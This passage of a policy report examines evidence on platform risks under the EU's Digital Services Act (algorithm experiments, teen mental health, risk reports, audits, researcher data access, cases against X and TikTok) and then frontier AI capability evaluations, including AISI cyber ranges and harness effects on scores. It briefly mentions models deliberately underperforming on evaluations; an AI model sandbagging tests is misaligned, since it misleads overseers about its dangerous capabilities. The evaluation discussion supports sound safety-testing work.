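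Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what people did while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts, and some of them began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This may also be why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had already used Meta's algorithms. An experiment that switches an algorithm off tests whether doing so reduces harm. Even if it does not, the algorithm may still have contributed to the harm earlier.

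Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default, and may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics, but they concede that they can't rule out differences in personality. Because they worked without X, they also had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on their assigned feed. X could also have changed its algorithm without telling anyone, as Meta did.

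### Test accounts and company experiments

Outsiders can also study an algorithm by opening test accounts that imitate users. One account might pose as a 13-year-old girl who lingers on dieting videos, while an otherwise identical account scrolls past them. If extreme dieting advice soon fills only the first account's feed, lingering caused the difference. This is good evidence of what the algorithm can do, but it does not show how many girls behave like the test account or how the videos affect them.

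Gauthier and colleagues made a similar comparison with real accounts. They recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see under each setting. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and conservative posts were about 20% more common.

Platform companies are in the best position to run experiments. They routinely test new features on randomly chosen users (A/B testing), with samples larger than any university could recruit. But these tests usually measure clicks and time spent, and the company decides which results to publish. If a company ran ten sound experiments on harm and published only the four that suited it, the public would get a false picture even if each published result were correct.

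Even the 2020 election project depended on Meta's consent. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

Researchers disagree most publicly about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Those who doubt it point to the weak correlations. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing research did not support the claim that social media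 changes adolescent health at the population level.

Neither result shows that social media is harmless. Orben and Przybylski's measure covers digital technology in general, including television and games, and some teenagers could be seriously harmed even if the average correlation is weak. The committee found the evidence insufficient, which is different from finding no effect.

Perhaps the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early years, when the company opened the site to one group of American colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that had not. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This design does not rely on volunteers, and it includes the effect of all of a student's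 friends joining too. But the students were mostly adults, and they used a much simpler Facebook than today's.

Deactivation experiments also suggest harm. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during France's 2022 presidential election. It combines the result with those of earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. However, these experiments provide little evidence about younger teenagers. The 2020 election project, for example, included nobody under 18. Overall, the evidence favours a small average harm to young adults, but there is much less evidence about 13-year-olds.

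Meta's internal research has come out partly through lawsuits. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts that describes "Project Mercury", a study Meta carried out in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing says Meta then ended the work without publishing it and explained internally that negative press coverage had influenced the participants. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped because the method was flawed.

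That objection is reasonable. Participants in a deactivation study know that they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But the published experiments have the same weakness. Allcott and colleagues reduced it somewhat by having their control group leave too, for one week. Since Project Mercury's result agrees with the published ones, it adds little to the evidence of harm. It matters more as a sign that the published studies may not be a fair sample of what companies have found.

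Internal surveys are weaker evidence that a platform causes harm. In slides that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, Facebook researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls who already had such issues and judged Instagram's effect themselves. A girl may be right that Instagram makes her feel worse, but she is guessing how she would feel without it. The answers are still a good reason to run an experiment.

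### From individuals to a whole society

Even a perfect experiment on individuals would leave much of a platform's effect on society unknown, because people influence one another. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a platform makes its users 5 points more hostile to the other party, and everyone else 4 points more hostile because newspapers, politicians and relatives pick up the tone. Researchers who take a few thousand people off the platform would compare 5 with 4 and find an effect of 1 point, even though society as a whole has become at least 4 points more hostile.

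The effect on society can also be smaller than the effect on individuals. If a feed wins votes for one party, rival parties may campaign harder and win them back. Allcott and colleagues say they could not measure such "general equilibrium" effects.

Researchers could capture some of this influence by randomising whole communities, for example by giving all the pupils at some schools a different feed. A girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends, but if her whole class quits, they may see more of each other. Facebook's staggered opening to colleges allowed a similar comparison, although the order was not random. Experiments like these still miss influences that reach every school, such as national politics.

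Researchers have no society untouched by social media to use as a control, and countries where few people use it also differ from the EU in wealth, politics and much else. Since December 2025 Australia has required major platforms to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, so researchers can compare its teenagers with those elsewhere. But anything else that changes in Australia at the same time will complicate the comparison.

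Short experiments may not show a platform's long-term effects. An effect too small to detect after three months could build up over ten years, or an effect could fade as people get used to the platform. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot capture cumulative effects over years. They checked whether people who had joined Facebook earlier responded differently and found no evidence that they did. This offers some reassurance, but everyone in the study had already been exposed to Facebook.

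Finally, an average can hide large effects on a few people. The 0.05 s.d. gain in well-being from leaving Facebook could mean that everybody feels slightly better, or that 5% of people improve by a full standard deviation and nobody else changes. Researchers can look for such a minority only if they can guess who belongs to it. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 effects in subgroups defined by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, and none was statistically significant. This makes large hidden effects in those groups less likely, but does not rule them out in other groups, such as people with eating disorders.

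Exposure can be just as uneven. In 2020, about 23% of US Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources, according to Rizoiu's summary of findings by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues. The experiment cut exposure to that content in the targeted feeds by about 70%. Even the heaviest consumers showed no change in attitudes, though the estimates for them are less precise.

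### Which claims platform data can support

Platform data best support two of the four kinds of claim that a risk assessment can make: that harmful material is present, and that people see a certain amount of it. They are weaker evidence of how badly people are harmed, because a log records that a child watched until two in the morning but not how she felt the next day.

Randomised changes to the feed are the right way to test claims about safeguards. They can show directly whether a change reduces how much of a given kind of content people see, and within weeks whether it affects them. A company could run such a test before most major redesigns and add surveys to its usual measures of clicks and time spent.

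Platform data can support only some claims about cause. Experiments can show how a particular change affects adults who agree to take part over a few weeks, but a platform's effect on a society over many years is still unknown. A company that cited the 2020 experiments as proof that its service does not polarize Europeans would be claiming far more than those experiments can support.

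## Who can check a platform's claims about its risks?

The company that runs a platform owns most of the logs and experiments that could settle a dispute about the platform's risks. Everyone else depends on what the company publishes, what its auditor reports, and what researchers and regulators can make it hand over.

### What anyone can read

ECNL read three rounds of risk reports (2023 to 2025) by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, paying particular attention to fundamental rights. Each report is more than 100 pages long. The later ones have a clearer structure, but ECNL found no meaningful improvement in their content.

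The ratings are especially hard to check. A company usually scores how severe and probable a risk is, then rates the "residual" risk that remains after its safeguards. X puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2, and low or negligible ones in Tier 3, but it doesn't disclose where the boundaries lie. In 2025 TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights "medium" without explaining which rights were most at risk, or how severe and likely the effects were.

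Suppose that 1 in 500 teenage users of an app receives a sexual message from an adult stranger each month. If the company has announced that it treats anything above 1 in 1,000 as a high risk, a reader can check its rating. Without a threshold, the company could call the risk high, medium or low, and nobody could show that the rating was wrong. It could also lower the rating the next year even if the figure stayed the same.

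Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, XVideos and Shein had changed their metrics in ways that make results harder to compare across years. Meta changed how it ranks risks and merged its Facebook and Instagram reports, which cut the page count by 45%. The new methods may well be better, but readers can't tell whether a lower rating reflects a safer service or only the new method.

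ECNL also found that platforms made many claims without providing data. YouTube says it checked its list of risks against every article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but does not publish the details. Facebook lists ways its moderation can go wrong, such as removing permitted posts, without reporting the extent to which each occurred that year. TikTok says it takes local and linguistic differences into account, but offers no evidence.

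X's separate transparency report is more informative about language. ECNL notes that X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. A staff count suggests where researchers should look first, but it does not measure how much harmful material speakers of those languages see.

ECNL's review can show that a claim lacks published support, but that doesn't make the claim false. Companies have reasons to publish little. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, points out that companies write their reports defensively because they expect litigants, campaigners and other governments to read them. Sullivan runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies.

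Companies can leave important information out of their risk reports. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* reviews the first round of reports and audits and criticises them for concentrating on what users post and neglecting how services are designed. For example, TikTok's first report describes a tool that lets teenagers and parents set a daily limit on screen time, but neither the report nor the audit considered whether the tool works. Documents from US lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors, so a reader who trusted the report would have thought the tool more effective than TikTok's staff did.

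YouTube did consider whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, but it too pointed to time-management tools without saying whether they reduce the risk. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that companies add user surveys and aggregated results from their product experiments to the reports. This would be especially useful for checking claims about safeguards.

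### What auditors see

The DSA requires companies to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and to answer their questions. An auditor can therefore read internal documents, as well as material that the company cuts from the public version of its report. In its 2023 report, X blacked out an entire table on how often it acted on content in different EU languages. Sullivan notes that the Commission had repeatedly raised X's neglect of regional and linguistic differences when it opened its investigation.

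Access is of limited use without a standard to measure the company against. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but nobody has written equivalent criteria for DSA risk assessments, and the Commission declined to include any in its rules for auditors. According to Sullivan, the company under audit often defined what the DSA required of it, and the auditor agreed to that definition and tested compliance with it. Such an audit can show that a company followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure would have found the main risks.

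The lack of a standard also makes it unwise to rank companies by their audit results, since one auditor may be stricter than another. Wikipedia was the only service in the first round to avoid any negative conclusion, but its auditor wrote that the shortcomings in Wikipedia's risk mitigation might have justified one if the Commission had established how to judge them.

Some auditors contradict the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its service "very low" in 2026. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. FTI also found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, and rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Negative opinions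 are probably more reliable than positive ones, because an auditor has no commercial reason to offend a client.

On the most disputed questions, however, many auditors give no opinion. In 2026, KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating all three. Deloitte left out seven risks at Shein, an online marketplace, for the same reason. The auditors argue that they cannot reach a conclusion without confidential information that regulators hold. That may be right, but these omissions leave the public without an independent opinion, sometimes for years, on the areas where regulators already suspect a problem. The Commission, for example, opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to reach its first decision.

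### Two routes to a platform's data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from very large services, a group that now includes ChatGPT.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public, such as posts, likes and shares | Non-public, such as what individual users saw |
| Who can apply | Researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
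| Who decides | The platform | The national regulator where the platform has its EU base |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Researchers who want access to a platform's data, whether public or non-public, must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). They may request only the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU. Those who want non-public data must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

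Public data can show that a kind of post exists and how it spreads. They are much less useful for checking prevalence, because logs of who viewed what are not public. They also leave out posts that moderators have already removed. Non-public data could fill these gaps. At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, the Commission official Victor Alamercery said researchers could request data such as individual exposure to content and the results of algorithm tests, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. An outsider could use test results to check a company's claim that a safeguard works.

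### An application step by step

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague for data from TikTok to study how paid influencers and political live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface failed to deliver reliably, and for non-public data, including reshares outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and internal guidelines for moderators.

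Applicants first have to consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. The regulator decides most applications because most very large services have their EU base in Ireland. Applicants then have to specify the non-public data they need, which is awkward because they don't know what a platform collects, as the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin points out. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial in a September 2026 lecture, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

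Researchers file the application through an online portal, either with the regulator in their own country or with the one where the platform is based. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Dutch regulator gives only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish regulator decides under Irish law, not under Dutch administrative law as the two had assumed. The Irish regulator has 80 working days (nearly four months) to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.

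On 19 February 2026 it rejected the application on five of seven points. The applicants had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers;
- explained fully enough that they were independent of commercial interests;
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- justified the data and the periods they asked for;
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data.

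The first failure was partly clerical, because all three worked full time at Dutch universities but had submitted their documents in a language that is not an official language of the Irish regulator. The other objections were more substantial. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept most of the blame and conclude that researchers should prepare such an application as a legal case, with help from their university's lawyers and data security staff.

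If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying the data and how researchers will get them, for example as a file or through a secure system that prevents copying. The regulator also publishes an overview of the request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, platforms can't automatically refuse because of commercial interests, though these may justify stricter conditions. The platform can propose mediation, but the regulator still makes the decision.

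A platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. The regulator can end a researcher's access if they no longer meet the conditions for it.

Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers who obtain platform data from sharing it outside their team, so peer reviewers could not recompute the results. A second team could request the same data, but it would need its own approval. Both teams would also rely on records the platform supplied. Alamercery acknowledged this and said researchers would need to compare those records with other sources, such as advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents.

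### What researchers had obtained by the end of 2026

National regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and common subjects were illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official told Brandstätter that no researcher had yet obtained access (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). According to Bruns, Weller reported in mid-September that regulators had still approved no applications. That is the latest known count, so it is uncertain whether they approved a first request before December.

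AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first applications. The civil-society organisation worries that the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results keep people from visiting news sites, which need the visitors to survive. In the first week of the new procedure, it asked through the German regulator for figures on how many people go on to a website after a search and how many stay on Google's page. If Weller was right, the request had still not been approved more than ten months later.

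Google could answer the first part of that question directly from its logs, but outsiders can see only the summaries, not the clicks. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily found summaries on German politics, some of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office. Later it found fewer summaries, and it couldn't tell whether Google had reacted to a complaint or changed the product for some other reason. It also didn't know whether Google had assessed the risks beforehand. According to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*, Google had given the Commission a special risk assessment before the EU launch, so the regulator could study a document that the applicants did not know existed.

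A platform has no part in the decision until a regulator approves an application, so the lack of approvals is not in itself evidence that platforms are obstructing research. The Irish regulator, which has to handle most of the cases, published its guidance for applicants only in February 2026, after the first applications had come in. Goanta and Iamnitchi concede that incomplete applications like theirs also lengthen the queue. Whatever the cause, the procedure produced no data in its first ten months, and so it added no evidence on systemic risk.

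### The case against X

Access to public data has a longer record, and the best-documented case concerns X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data, and the rest concerned X's verified accounts and advertising transparency.

In January 2026 the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives made the Commission's reasoning public by releasing a partly redacted copy of the decision, which it presented as proof of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026) reply in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the data at issue were already visible on X. Anyone could buy the same access from X for $5,000 or more a month.

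For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three part-time employees handled applications. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but required applicants to answer within two weeks. It would ask for details on one point and then reject the application over another. The Commission treats a processing time of more than two months as an undue delay.

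In May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of applications. Most other acceptance figures are blacked out in the released copy, so that month's rate may have been unusually low or high. The reasons for refusal also matter, because a platform could properly reject 95% of applications if that many came from people who did not qualify. The Commission found that X's grounds for refusal were often wrong. X had turned away researchers outside the EU, although the law requires only that the research concern risks in the EU. It had also insisted that a project be "directly and exclusively" about those risks, which could exclude a study of election interference in both EU and non-EU countries.

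The Commission also ruled on scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, which X's terms prohibited. Under the decision, a platform may not impose a blanket ban on scraping by researchers who meet the legal conditions, and those researchers need no permission in advance. If X supplied an incomplete set of posts, researchers could compare it with a sample they had scraped themselves and find omissions they might otherwise never notice.

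The Commission's evidence included outside research, exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts, and a tracker in which applicants record how platforms respond to them. X objected to some of this material, including a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. The Commission replied that the value of evidence depends on careful method and relevance to the case, and that evidence can be valuable without large samples, senior academics or peer review.

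This seems right for the claims at issue, because a few dozen authentic emails are enough to prove that X asked repetitive questions or gave unlawful reasons. The tracker can't reliably show what share of applications X rejected, because applicants who had a bad experience are more likely to report it. X's internal records are a better source for that, and the Commission could demand them. Seiling, who gives a favourable account of the decision, has a stake in it as coordinator of the project that runs the tracker.

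### The Berlin judgment

Researchers have also sued to enforce their right to public data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin organisation, sued X for data on an election in Germany and lost because the court found that it had waited too long to claim that the matter was urgent. When DRI began a project on the 2026 Hungarian election, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. The regional court dismissed this case as well, ruling that it had no jurisdiction.

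On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin reversed that decision and ordered X to give DRI access to its public data until 30 June, without limits on volume. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains the reasoning from the winning side.

The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It treated the refusal of data as a tort (a civil wrong), so DRI could sue where it was based instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals count as researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims.

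Speed is perhaps the ruling's main benefit for research on elections. Hungary voted in April, and an application for non-public data can take nearly four months to reach a first decision. But the ruling came in urgent proceedings and covered only one project. Other German courts are not strictly bound by it, though Alvarado Rincón and colleagues expect many to follow it. Courts elsewhere in the EU may read the law differently.

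In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its practices, after finding a first version inadequate. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X promised to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data, to stop excluding them by mistake, to process applications faster, and to provide free access in suitable volumes. The Commission has not disclosed how X will vet applicants or how long it may take. X had granted direct access to none of the researchers whose applications are on the tracker, so an increase should be easy to see, even in a sample of volunteers. X's legal challenge to the decision was still pending in July and could undo some of these duties if it succeeds.

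### How the Commission tests a risk assessment

X's failures on data access were fairly easy to prove, because it is simple to check whether a platform answered an application within two months. Sullivan noted in early 2025 that the Commission's July 2024 preliminary findings against X concerned similarly verifiable matters, not whether the company had done enough about a risk. To show that a risk assessment is inadequate, the Commission usually needs to find out what the company knew about the risk.

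Under the DSA, the European Commission can check a platform's claims by demanding information and documents, inspecting premises, copying records, and requiring the company to explain its algorithms or open its databases. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information, and up to 6% for breaching the DSA's main duties.

The Commission can also order a company to keep documents it might otherwise delete, such as emails or test results that would show what it expected at launch. In January 2026 it ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. It then opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. X acknowledges in its 2026 risk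 report that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir note that the report mostly discusses images made elsewhere.

Sometimes the Commission can test a claim without the company's records. In its investigation of Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, it used a mystery-shopping exercise, in which testers buy goods as ordinary customers would. In July 2025 it announced that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. Its preliminary view was that Temu's risk assessment was inaccurate, partly because Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission has since fined Temu. Mystery shopping is an independent test of what is on sale, and an outside organisation with enough money could repeat it, but it doesn't measure how many people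 the goods injure.

For addictive design, the company's own data are harder to replace. In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok over endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It had examined TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, reviewed scientific research, and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. In its view, TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, which is consistent with the doubts TikTok's own teams expressed in the US court documents.

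These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the Commission's file and respond before any final decision. The Commission has an easier claim to prove than a scientist studying whether TikTok damages teenagers' mental health. It can prove that an assessment was inadequate by showing that the company ignored relevant records, even if the size of the harm is unknown.

The remedies need stronger evidence. The Commission suggested that TikTok switch off endless scrolling after a time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. Nobody can tell from a risk report how much more children would sleep as a result. TikTok could measure this with a randomised test, and the Commission could demand the results.

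## What does a capability evaluation show about a model's risk?

A new frontier model has no usage records before its release, so developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test whether and how often a model can complete tasks relevant to a risk. These tests can show fairly directly that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that it cannot. Even a perfect test of ability would not show how likely anyone is to use that ability for harm.

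### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation begins with scenarios of how a harm could come about, which the Code of Practice requires developers to write for each systemic risk. A scenario for cyberattacks might involve a criminal who has already got into a company's network and uses a model to take over the rest of it.

Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they build tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from a range called The Last Ones, where the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's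 network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance through the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. This step is called elicitation. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), models on The Last Ones had a standard set of hacking tools and a simple agent program that let them run a command, read the result and choose the next command. They could use up to 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

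The simplest score is the share of attempts that reach the goal. AISI also counts the steps completed, because a model that always gets stuck on the last step is closer to being dangerous than one that can't get past the first. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

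Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold. The Code requires measurable "risk tiers" that refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not reached. Developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but CSET points out that they must define the tiers beforehand, which makes it harder to move a threshold just before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in AI self-improvement.

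A result such as 3 out of 10 supports the claim that a harm is possible. It does not give the probability of a real attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what defences they meet. It also does not show how much the model adds, because measuring that takes experiments with human participants.

### What the Code requires of a test

Under the Code, an evaluation must be reproducible, and its results must be accurate for the test as the developer ran it (internal validity) and a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. For internal validity, the Code's examples include using large enough samples, keeping test material out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading through what the model did. To show that the results also hold outside the test, a developer can document how the test environment differs from real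 conditions.

The Code sets two minimum levels for elicitation. Developers must draw out at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in their scenario could, and they must test it with tools and software like those their customers will have. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming.

Good elicitation takes time and money. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Testers also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. Where appropriate, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

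Verifying that a developer has matched the attackers is hard because the developer has to guess before release what thousands of people may discover afterwards. The safety margin must allow for under-elicitation (failing to draw out everything the model can do), but the Code gives no figure for the margin. The lighter tests that developers run during training don't have to meet any of these standards.

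### Why a failure shows less than a success

If a model takes over a simulated network in a sound test, it has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had bad luck, the wrong tools or too small a budget.

A model that is capable of a task can still fail every attempt in a small test by chance. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above that level. A hundred straight failures would lower the limit to about 3%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%.

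A 3% success rate can still pose a risk, because an attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95%. A small test can easily miss this ability, since a tester who made only ten attempts with the same model would see no success about 74% of the time.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. But a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the hundredth time for the same reason as the first. In a real attack, a failure may also alert the defenders, although a criminal with no particular target can try a different company each time.

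Models sometimes fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the danger it was meant to measure. AISI built a second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the sections with ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

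The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also describes the newer version as much stronger, and thinks the existence of two versions partly explains why people disagreed about how capable Mythos Preview was. A developer that improves a model after testing it can't assume that the old results still apply.

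### How the set-up changes the score

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model's score can depend heavily on elicitation. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and does not test dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics.

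OpenAI traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

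OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own models. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found an even larger gap when it tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Some of the results appear below. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

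| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored far higher at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it. On the Standard harness, more effort did not reliably help, and a tester who tried only the "low" setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%.

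The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. That matters more for a risk assessment, because the Code requires testers to match the conditions in which people will use the model, and attackers also have access to those features.

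Comparing scores from different set-ups can exaggerate the difference between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but much of the rest of the reported gap came from the harness.

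The computing budget has a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's two ranges and finds that each tenfold increase in the budget adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no point at which this stopped. Mythos Preview was also still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens. A developer that stops testing at 10 million tokens will therefore probably underestimate what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

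A low token limit can still be useful. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The results are suitable for measuring progress from one model to the next, but not for showing that a model is safe.

### Faulty tasks and disputed scores

Some tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests whether models can fix problems in real software and checks their solutions automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve. The automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is at least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

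A faulty check makes a model look weaker than it is, and a problem the model has already seen makes it look stronger. Nobody can correct the total score without knowing how much each fault changed it.

Epoch AI found errors in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. The corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Neither benchmark directly measures dangerous abilities, but if two such prominent tests contained so many errors, a developer's own confidential tests may too.

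Even with sound tasks, testers may disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, ran into this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would take. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep working.

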